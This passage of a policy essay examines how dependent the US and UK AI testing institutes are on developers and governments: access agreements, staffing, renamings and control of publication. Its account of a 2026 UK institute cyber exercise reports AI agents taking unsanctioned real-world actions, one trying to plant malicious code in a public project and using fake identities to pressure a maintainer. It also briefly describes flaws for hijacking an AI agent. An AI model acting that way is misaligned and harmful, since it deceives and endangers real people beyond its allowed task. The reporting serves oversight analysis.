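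Neither government seems to want to leave its institute short of money at present, and OpenAI is among those asking Washington to give the American institute more. Congress could use this support to write into the appropriations act itself that the institute gets "no less than" a stated sum, wording the explanatory statement already uses for NIST's AI research as a whole. Officials then could not lawfully spend that money on something else. Congress could still end the funding, but it would have to do so openly.

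## How far do the institutes depend on the companies they test?

Even an institute with a secure budget depends on developers for access to unreleased models, because no law in Britain or the United States gives it a right to demand that access. The institutes also recruit from the developers, lose staff to them and consult them on methods.

### From agreement to test

An institute's access to a company's models begins with a written agreement. The US institute signed its first two in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks together, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.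 *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) points out that the agreements are not legally binding.

In May 2026 the institute added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the institute had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from other departments can take part through TRAINS, a task force the institute convenes.

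The administration did not disclose the details, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, so outsiders can't check how much notice developers must give or whether they may object to a published result.

Britain's published agreements promise less. In the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, a "voluntary, not legally binding" document from July 2025, the government and OpenAI agree to work together to understand and reduce security risks. That work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the UK institute.

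The *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* provides for closer technical work between the company and the institute, and gives British scientists priority access to the company's research tools. The government is thus asking the companies its institute tests for help with science and economic growth, so ministers have their own reasons to stay on good terms with them.

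Once an agreement is in place, the developer gives the testers access to a particular version of the model. Public versions usually have filters that block dangerous requests. Testers who see only the public version can learn how well the filters work, but they may miss what the model could do for someone who got past them. NIST says developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* says the UK institute can switch off developers' filters because it is a "trusted testing partner". But a developer could start offering a version with the filters left on without ending the agreement.

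NIST's announcements set no minimum testing period, although a thorough test can take several weeks. In June 2026 a presidential order set up a separate voluntary process that lets American agencies test a model in secret for up to 30 days before its developer gives it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge, while the Commerce Department, the US institute's parent, has only a consultative role. If the agencies run out of time or disagree with the developer about a flaw, the developer can apparently release the model anyway.

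A developer that refuses to take part breaks no law. The institute can complain publicly, or wait for the release and test the public version. In April 2024, five months after leading companies agreed at the Bletchley Park summit to government testing, Politico reported that several of them had still not given the UK institute a model before release.

### The interruption in autumn 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first letting the UK institute test it, although it had given access to similar American organisations. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), which cites the Financial Times, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

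On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request covered the models released that week.

The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models abroad. The official justified this by saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that a British official confirmed the request. Anthropic appears to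 have complied, since it had announced it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners. OpenAI's response is less clear because it declined to comment.

The administration then reversed its decision and allowed developers to share models with Britain, but did not oblige them to. The Telegraph first reported the change on 11 October, and the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported it the next day.

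Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, apparently counting from Politico's report. The disruption lasted nearly six weeks if the count starts with Mythos 5.1, and the two companies released at least four models in that time.

The UK institute could lose access in this way without quarrelling with any company. It depends on the companies' goodwill, and the companies have to stay on good terms with the American government. A British law could require companies to share the models they sell in Britain, but the American government could still stop them from exporting unreleased models.

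### Staff, advice and lobbying

Many people who know how to test frontier models learned at a company that builds them. Jade Leung, now the UK institute's vice-chair, used to work at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano ran a research team at OpenAI before joining the US institute in 2024 as its head of AI safety.

People also move from the institutes to the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, who was the US institute's director when it signed its agreement with Anthropic, left in February 2025 and joined the company soon afterwards. No public evidence suggests that she favoured Anthropic while in office, but a tester who hopes for a job at a company has a reason not to offend it.

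The main published conflict-of-interest rules are those for civil servants in general:

- In the United States, federal officials may not work on a matter that affects their own financial interests. They normally stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency permits an exception. After leaving, they may never represent a new employer before the government on a specific case that they handled themselves.
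- In Britain, civil servants must declare their interests. For up to two years after leaving, they may need permission to take an outside job, and the government can attach conditions or impose a delay.

These rules deal better with shareholdings and lobbying than with staff's inside knowledge or career hopes. American law generally lets a former official advise a new employer behind the scenes, which could include explaining how the government tests models. The rules can also deprive a small institute of expertise, because staff who step aside from a former employer's model may be the ones who understand it best. Stricter rules would make recruitment harder. The Trump administration evidently thought a past job could matter a great deal, since in April 2026 it removed the US institute's new director, Collin Burns, within days of his appointment because he had worked at Anthropic.

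Companies also help shape testing methods. In February 2024 the Commerce Department announced a consortium of more than 200 members, attached to the US institute. Members included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with universities, non-profit groups and state and local governments. They signed research agreements with NIST and worked on guidelines for measuring what models can do and for "red-teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The consortium does not decide test results, but the choice of method affects what a test can find, and a large company can afford to send more specialists to meetings than a non-profit group can.

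OTA also involved industry, but its advisory panels included labour and consumer groups alongside company representatives, and its Board could see whose criticisms the staff had rejected. In a confidential AI test, the developer usually sees the results but its critics do not. If the developer persuades the testers to soften a sentence, nobody with an opposing interest is there to object. The consortium's broad membership does not solve this, because its members discuss methods and do not review the findings on a particular model.

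Some companies also lobby for the US institute. In June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to fund the Commerce Department's testing and to reject any requirement for government approval before a release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). Under that proposal the institute would have more money but still no power to delay OpenAI's products. An institute that relies on a company to argue for its budget has another reason to avoid upsetting that company, much as the UK institute may hesitate to embarrass donors to its grant fund.

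In September OpenAI went further and asked for compulsory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory evaluations of models before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports a plan to make companies submit to third-party safety reviews.

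A company that wanted only a harmless tester would have had little reason to ask for compulsory tests. But a company could still have had a commercial motive for asking, because rich companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones. The DeepLearning.AI article warns that large developers could use them against open-source competitors, which would be another form of regulatory capture.

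### Does dependence soften the findings?

Dependence could soften an institute's findings even if nobody behaved corruptly. The institute will want to test the company's next model too, and its staff know that a harsh public report might mean that model arrives later or with its filters on. So they might choose milder words, report the worst results only in private, or concentrate on risks that the company is happy to discuss. The regulatory capture that Iyer described could happen in this way. The Flemish institute avoided public debate, which suggests that an assessor can become cautious without anyone ordering it to.

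The UK institute's behaviour in the summer of 2026 is some of the best evidence against this argument. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been running a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

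Staff stopped the tests within an hour and then reviewed all 122 runs, which involved seven models. In ten of the runs they found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that several cases had come close to causing it.

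The institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It named both companies, even though it still needed access to their next models, and wrote that it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly" in the real world without specific prompting. This suggests that an institute will not always hide or blur a result that embarrasses a developer.

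The case is not conclusive, because the institute had little chance of keeping the incident secret. The agent had left traces on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the institute had to warn GitHub and others the agent had targeted. The institute was also reporting its own mistakes. It had not monitored the agents while the test was running, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the task was impossible within its intended limits. Taking part of the blame made the report easier for Anthropic to accept. AISI also stressed that the public could not buy the models in the form it had tested. That caveat was fair, but a tester anxious to please a developer would have included it too.

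In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic accepts the main finding that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and that these affected real people. The paper appeared in October alongside a separate report on the institute's website.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute four weeks after the August report. The American government's policy explains this better than a wish to punish the institute does. Anthropic said at the time that only American organisations could have the model, and the White House later made the same request of OpenAI. But outsiders know about the request mainly because officials talked to journalists. A company acting alone could have passed off a reprisal as an ordinary delay.

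The American record is harder to interpret. By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. One published evaluation compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public benchmarks and a test of the institute's own. Because the model could be downloaded, the institute did not need DeepSeek's goodwill to test it. Fear of American developers might well lead the institute to publish more about a Chinese company than about them, but so might an administration's wish to show off American technology. Secrecy rules could also prevent the institute from publishing results on unreleased models.

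### What companies gain from a credible tester

Companies also have reasons to accept unfavourable test results. Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes deep access to their systems in 2025, partly to improve their own safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. Developers would rather have government testers find a flaw before criminals do. Government testers can also draw on secret knowledge about weapons that a company may have no other way to get.

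A reputation for honesty also makes an institute more useful to the companies it tests. Customers and foreign governments would learn nothing from a good result if the institute never reported a bad one. A developer that wants to cite the institute's work as evidence of safety therefore has an interest in letting it report failures, at least some of the time.

This argument is most convincing when the developer can fix the problem. A company benefits if testers privately report a hole in a filter. It has much less to gain if they publicly report, just before a launch, a danger that nobody knows how to remove. These benefits therefore explain why companies cooperate and listen to private criticism, but they give companies little reason to want the criticism published.

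Developers can also choose other testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the UK institute faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. A company that disliked one tester's approach could work with another and still say that outsiders had examined its model.

### When governments can compel

The EU's AI Office can demand access to companies' models rather than rely on their goodwill. The office is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model either when the provider's documents don't show whether it is following the rules or to investigate "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It can demand access through a software interface or other technical means, including to source code.

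A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the EU market. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. If the Commission appoints outside experts to carry out an evaluation, the Act requires them to be independent of AI providers.

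The main gap in these powers is before release, when the voluntary agreements are most useful. The Act applies to models placed on the EU market and exempts research and testing before then. It therefore gives the AI Office no clear right to examine an unreleased model, or one like Mythos 5.1 that a company offers only to American organisations. The office may have to start later than a voluntary tester, but once the Act applies, a company can't legally refuse to let it test a model.

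On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used its authority over exports of sensitive technology to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 could find security flaws in software, and Fable 5 was its public version. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users and, according to an October 2026 article in Lawfare, restored them on 1 July.

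Officials had apparently acted on a tip from another company that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The Brennan Center called the government's stated concerns vague and noted that the government had acted before the new classified testing process could begin. Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Defense Department at the time because it wanted to limit military use of its models. Some people asked whether the dispute had influenced the order, but the administration's allies denied that it had.

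Later that month, Semafor reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users. Semafor described the new American reviews as "nominally voluntary". After what had happened to Anthropic, a developer could hardly feel free to ignore a request from the administration.

Making access compulsory can remove a developer's veto, but it does not end every kind of dependence. An institute would still recruit from the industry and might need the developer's engineers to explain an unfamiliar system. Companies could also lobby the officials above the testers. According to the Brennan Center, media reports credited David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser until March, with helping to delay the June order. He dropped his opposition after the administration shortened the testing period. Some developers had made large donations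 to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

A power to compel companies may replace dependence on industry with political control, depending largely on the limits on that power. The AI Act specifies when the office may demand a model and caps the fines, which companies can challenge in court. The Commission is still political, and it might go easy on an American company to avoid a trade dispute, but these limits make it harder to punish a company for an unrelated quarrel. The American export order did not depend on a completed safety test, so the administration could stop a model without any finding from its own institute.

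The same distinction would matter if Britain gave the UK institute a right to test models. If ministers could decide case by case when to use that right, companies would have more reason to lobby them and less reason to court the testers.

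## What did changes of government do to the US and UK institutes?

Both institutes came under a new governing party within fifteen months of their founding. Labour took over the British one in July 2024, and Donald Trump's Republican administration took over the American one in January 2025. Each government kept its institute but renamed it and removed some subjects from its remit. The American institute then had a much more turbulent year in 2026, although the president had not changed.

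### From Biden to Trump

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute the following month to support the work the order had assigned to the department, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). In slides from June 2024, NIST (2024) described the institute's mission as advancing the science of AI safety and the adoption of that science. When NIST published the institute's strategy, it explained that the strategy rested on the principles that AI can be beneficial only if it is safe and that making it safe depends on science.

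Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, had been an economic adviser in Biden's White House and helped to draft his executive order on AI. Her White House background gave the institute influence while Biden was president, but it also tied the institute to him. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order. Bills to establish the institute in law had sponsors from both parties, but Congress passed none before Biden left office.

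Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This removed the document that explained what the institute was for, but it did not abolish the institute, which the Commerce Department had set up and could keep. Three days later, he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Kelly left in early February. White House advisers seldom stay long under a president of the other party, so her departure is weak evidence of interference with the institute's work.

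The first clear sign of a new direction came in March, when Wired reported that NIST had sent a revised research agreement to members of the institute's consortium. NIST had removed mentions of "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The institute itself did not get a new mission until June.

### The new task list

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had long used national security as an excuse for "censorship and regulations". The complaint did not fit the institute, which had never had the power to censor or regulate anyone. Its agreements with developers were voluntary under both Biden and Trump.

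The statement ended with a list of tasks, which the table compares with what the institute did before.

| Task | Under Biden | In Lutnick's list |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Yes | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Yes | Kept |
| Work with defence and security agencies | Yes | Kept |
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | For safety in general | Mainly for security |
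| Models that act harmfully by themselves | Biden ordered tests in October 2024 | Not mentioned |
| Risks to individual rights; ways to identify AI-generated content | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Foreign AI systems | No separate task | Added |
| Work abroad | Led a network of safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensure American "dominance" of standards |

Lutnick kept more of the institute's Biden-era role than his language implied. In October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum making the institute the government's primary point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing and directing it to check whether new models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. A month later his administration set up TRAINS, the task force that brings in specialists from the defence, energy and homeland security departments. Lutnick's list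 includes the same dangers and departments, and it describes the institute as industry's "primary point of contact", almost in the memorandum's words.

The omissions are harder to interpret. Lutnick introduced the cyber, biological and chemical dangers with "such as", so the list did not forbid the institute to study others. But staff who wanted to study a danger nobody had yet demonstrated would have had to justify it to superiors who had asked for demonstrable dangers. Biden's memorandum had also asked for tests of whether a model could carry out malicious acts autonomously. That concern looked speculative to many people in 2025, but no longer did by the summer of 2026, when AI agents were attacking real targets during tests.

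The tasks about foreign AI were the largest addition to the testing. The institute was to assess the abilities of "adversary" systems, how widely people were adopting them, and whether they contained backdoors, which are hidden features that let somebody misuse a system later. It was also to look for "malign foreign influence". The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, added a search for Chinese government talking points and censorship in Chinese models. When the institute evaluated several DeepSeek models in September 2025, it found they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it used for comparison.

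That finding is useful to anyone considering DeepSeek. It also comes from a study of political bias, done a few months after NIST removed "fairness" from its consortium's agreement. The administration still wanted research on what models say about politics, but it had changed whose models the institute should examine and which kinds of bias mattered.

The institute's work abroad changed most. In November 2024 it had hosted the first meeting, in San Francisco, of an international network of AI safety institutes, where members discussed common methods of testing. Under the new list it was to oppose foreign regulation instead. That task requires taking a position on policy, unlike looking for backdoors in a Chinese model.

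Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought the core mission was intact and credited support from industry, the public and lawmakers of both parties (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The day after the announcement, Carvao (2025) described the change as a shift of emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". He also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators and then promised to hold their systems to national security standards.

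MacKenzie was right about the tests, at least on paper. But his group wanted the institute to survive, and after months of uncertainty the group had good reason to welcome any version that survived. Carvao's reading fits the whole list better because the list includes new duties abroad.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as the new director. He lost the post within days, and there are two accounts of why.

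The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The Commerce Department gave a milder account to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said that the department had decided on a different direction while he was still completing the formalities of joining (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). By that account he had not fully become director, but the Associated Press later wrote that the government had hired and then fired him.

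The accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the department did not explain why it wanted a different direction, and a White House objection would be reason enough. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Yet the government was still using Anthropic's technology. Mitchell cites a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities.

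There was a reasonable argument against appointing Burns, because he would have overseen tests of models made by Anthropic, his former employer, and by its competitors. If he had recused himself from matters involving Anthropic for the usual year, he would have missed some of the institute's most important work. But if this was the concern, the department should have raised it before choosing him, because his career was public knowledge. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and neither account mentions any objection to that.

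The administration also did not apply a general rule against people from the industry. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came to the White House from Scale AI, which has since built tests with the institute. The Post's explanation that the White House objected to Anthropic in particular fits these facts better than a general worry about conflicts of interest.

Sinclair Weeks tried to dismiss Allen Astin in 1953 after the bureau published a result that Weeks disliked, whereas Burns was removed before producing any results as director. A government that screens out directors this early has less need to dismiss them later, and the public never learns what they would have found.

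The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. A spokesman said that Fall would bring "the scientific leadership needed to ensure America leads the world" in evaluating frontier models. Fall was a politically safer choice than Burns, but he also had relevant experience, since the Office of Science runs most of America's national laboratories.

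Fall seems to have had little part in the administration's largest decision about a model that year. In June Lutnick signed the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes Lutnick negotiating over access to advanced models on the sidelines of a G7 summit while Fall held technical meetings in Washington. The article lists the officials then running AI policy, including the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff, but mentions Fall only in the entry on Lutnick.

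On 20 July the department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. It gave no reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the search for a successor had been under way for several weeks (Axios, *Scoop*). This may be true, but the department gave no hint of a temporary appointment in April, when its statement called Fall the institute's "next Director".

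Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He had taken charge of NIST three weeks earlier and kept that job. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the institute still had none when the Associated Press examined it in early November, sixteen weeks after Fall's resignation.

The institute's technical staff can keep evaluating models during a long vacancy, and the institute signed agreements with three more developers in May, between the two departures. But the staff need a permanent director to argue with other parts of the government. Raman has all of NIST's laboratories to defend, so he has good reason to avoid a quarrel with the White House over one small unit. OTA's reputation, by comparison, rose under John Gibbons, who ran it for 14 years and had time to win over people who had distrusted it.

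### A second name and a second chain of command

The institute's next change of name began with Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", which he told the United Nations in September 2026 made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The executive order he signed on 29 September mentions no other consultation, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

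The order directed agencies to use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It did not change existing rules, contracts or grants, and it kept the legal definition that already applied to AI. It gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The day after the order, NIST edited its general web page on AI, first published in 2017 and now titled *Super intelligence*. By late October the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

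No public evidence indicates that the second renaming changed the institute's tasks. NIST still describes it as industry's main contact for testing, in the same words it used in 2025. The new name may confuse outsiders, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and the institute mostly tests models well short of that. The renaming does show that the president had the authority to change a scientific body's name within weeks of thinking of a new word, and that nobody at the institute could refuse.

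A more important change had begun in about April 2026, when Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, both White House officials, to manage the institute jointly with him. The public learned of this only in October, when The Information, a technology news site, reported it, citing a senior Commerce official. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story. The administration now planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official mentioned coordination problems.

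In November, the Associated Press story carried by ABC News described the request to report informally to a White House office. That request may be part of the same plan or a looser version of it. Both stories rely on anonymous officials, and neither establishes whether the three officials have moved or whether anyone in the White House has asked the staff to change a finding.

Some people thought the change could help the institute, because officials who work close to the president are more prominent and can get money more easily. This is plausible, because a small unit inside NIST has two layers of managers above it who may prefer to spend the money elsewhere. Warnings would also reach the president's advisers sooner. In June Axios had described a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over how to respond to dangerous models. Testers who work directly for one of the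 officials involved might at least get technical facts into such arguments.

But the same clash shows that the staff would be joining a divided group of officials. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had acted too slowly. A finding about a dangerous model would support one side against the other, so each would have a reason to question or promote it. Cairncross, a former Republican National Committee official, also ran the office that asked American companies in September to keep new models from the UK institute. Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down the US institute's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the new arrangement would make it easier to do without a written order.

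Bruce Bimber's theory about OTA suggests a further risk in moving the institute's officials from a department to the White House. They would have fewer masters to satisfy, and so more to gain from loyalty than from neutrality.

It is also unclear how much the president relies on the institute. When the Associated Press asked about it in November, the White House replied that Trump had established a new Super Intelligence Force and had commissioned a report on the risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In September he had asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The administration had not explained how it would check compliance, which would be natural work for a government tester. If the president takes his advice on AI risk from other people, the institute may gain little prominence from being close to him.

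### Britain keeps its institute

The UK institute grew out of a task force that the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak set up in 2023. He made the institute one of the main results of his AI summit at Bletchley Park that November. It was closely identified with him, as the American institute was with Biden. Labour defeated him in a landslide eight months after the summit.

Labour kept the UK institute, along with its funding and leading scientists, although it dropped other AI projects it had inherited. In August 2024 it shelved £1.3 billion of planned spending on computing, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Henry de Zoete, now one of the institute's two directors, had advised the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI. The Trump administration, by contrast, would not accept a director for the US institute because of a company that person had worked for.

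Labour's 2024 manifesto proposed binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. That November, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations and make the institute an arm's-length body, which is a public body with its own leadership and some separation from ministers. This would have given the institute formal protection it has never had.

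The government did not introduce the bill, but in February 2025 Kyle announced that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. His department said that it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with his department's statement. The new remit discourages studies like the early experiment in which a model gave different career advice to richer and poorer teenagers.

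Sunak's Conservative government had founded the institute to examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control over AI. Labour removed bias from that remit, although it is the party further to the left. Critics, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected that the harms Labour had dropped were already affecting people.

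Many suspected that the change was meant to please Washington. Three days before the announcement, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance had said he was there to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on the same day that Vance, also speaking there, accused European governments, including Britain's, of restricting free speech. The timing makes the suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it. Kyle's explanation, that the institute should concentrate on the gravest dangers, is also consistent with its earlier work, most of which already dealt with those dangers.

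The British change was narrower than the American one. The institute gained no duty to promote British technology or oppose foreign regulation. Under the "security" name, it continued to study social effects, including how AI persuades people and how users come to rely on chatbots emotionally. It also expanded its work on the loss of human control. The grant fund for alignment research began in July 2025, five months after the renaming, and in August 2026 the institute described autonomy and deception as the main lessons of its own testing accident.

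Andy Burnham, also of the Labour Party, was prime minister by November 2026. The institute has continued under him, with its budget about to grow and its directors writing to him personally. Two years after Kyle's promise, it still has no statute, so ministers can rename, redirect or close it as easily as before.

Both main parties in Britain wanted the institute, so the change of government in 2024 did not test what would happen to it under a government that did not want it. OTA and the Danish Board also had support from several parties for years before they lost their funding.

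### Partisan reversal or a shift towards security?

The US and UK institutes appear to have changed in similar ways. Britain removed "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States did the same less than four months later. In December 2025 the international network of institutes also dropped the word and became a network for "measurement, evaluation and science". Both national institutes focused on cyberattacks and weapons and moved away from work on bias.

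This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two cases are not independent. If Kyle dropped bias and free speech partly to stay on good terms with Trump, the American election indirectly contributed to the British change.

Biden's memorandum is better evidence because he signed it in October 2024, before the election. His administration was already directing the institute towards national security, for reasons that did not depend on who would win. Governments have laboratories that study weapons and know how to keep secrets about them, but they have no comparable advantage in judging whether a chatbot is fair. Companies were also more willing to accept help with weapons risks than criticism about fairness. Under Kamala Harris, the institute would probably have kept its name and its work on individual rights, but it would have spent much of its time on the same tests.

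The Trump administration moved back towards some of Biden's policies after new models that could find security flaws in software made testing harder to dismiss as a Democratic project. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that Trump's order of June 2026 treats AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". It also notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump revoked on his first day in office. This shift did not particularly favour the institute, because Trump gave the leading roles in the new classified process to other agencies.

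A substantial part of the American change was still partisan. Security does not require an institute to oppose foreign regulation, and it does not explain why NIST removed "responsible AI" from a research agreement. Lutnick's talk of censorship came from Republican complaints about the previous administration. These changes followed directly from the election, and a Democratic president could reverse them just as quickly.

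The events of 2026 fit neither explanation well. Burns got and lost the post, Fall arrived and left, and the institute was renamed twice, all while Trump was president. A quarrel with one company, rivalry among senior officials and the president's preferences about wording all affected the institute. Elections did change the American institute's mission, but its greatest instability came between elections, from disputes inside a single administration.

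### Redirecting and closing

OTA's opponents could not have changed it the way Lutnick changed the US institute. They would have had to amend the law governing OTA to give it a new mission, and they would have needed a vote from the other party on its evenly divided board to replace its director. Closing OTA was easier because it required only a majority vote on the budget, but that still meant a public fight in both chambers of Congress.

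An executive that controls an institute can change it without such a fight. Lutnick made the 2025 changes in a press statement of about a page. They were public, but they gave opponents little to campaign against, since the institute still existed, still tested models and kept most of its tasks. Some of its supporters were relieved. The later changes were less visible. Lutnick's invitation to the two White House officials was first reported six months after he made it. By August, members of Congress were asking why the institute had stopped publishing reports on certain models, but they apparently had not heard who was helping to run it.

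Redirecting an institute can also serve a government better than closing it. In 1995, Republicans saved $22 million by abolishing OTA but lost its expertise. The Trump administration kept a team of specialists, their agreements with the leading developers and the authority of a scientific agency, and could apply all of these to questions it chose, such as the faults of Chinese models. Readers of a NIST evaluation cannot easily tell which other evaluations the staff would have chosen to do.

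For anyone who wants government testing to last, redirecting an institute has a large advantage over closing it because a later government can reverse the change more easily. OTA has stayed shut for three decades, while a future Commerce Secretary could restore the US institute's 2024 tasks with another press statement. Restoring the staff would take longer. The Associated Press reported departures from the institute, and those who left may hesitate to return to a body whose purpose depends on the next election or a dispute within the White House.

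## Who decides what the institutes may publish?

The US institute has completed dozens of evaluations but published only a handful of reports on particular models. The UK institute publishes more but also withholds some results. Neither has a legal right to publish what it finds. In both countries, the company that built the model, the institute's parent ministry and the security agencies can each hold back a finding.

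### Who can hold a finding back

A developer's influence over publication starts with the agreement that gives an institute access to its models. The US institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the administration has not disclosed the terms of later agreements. US law also makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal a company's trade secrets without authorization.

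The public may therefore hear of a finding only if the developer chooses to describe it. CyberScoop covered one such case, in which OpenAI's work with NIST turned up two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's AI agent. An attacker could have combined them with a known technique for hijacking agents to control the computers the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the flaws useless to an attacker. The company disclosed these flaws itself, but it would have had less reason to disclose one it couldn't fix.

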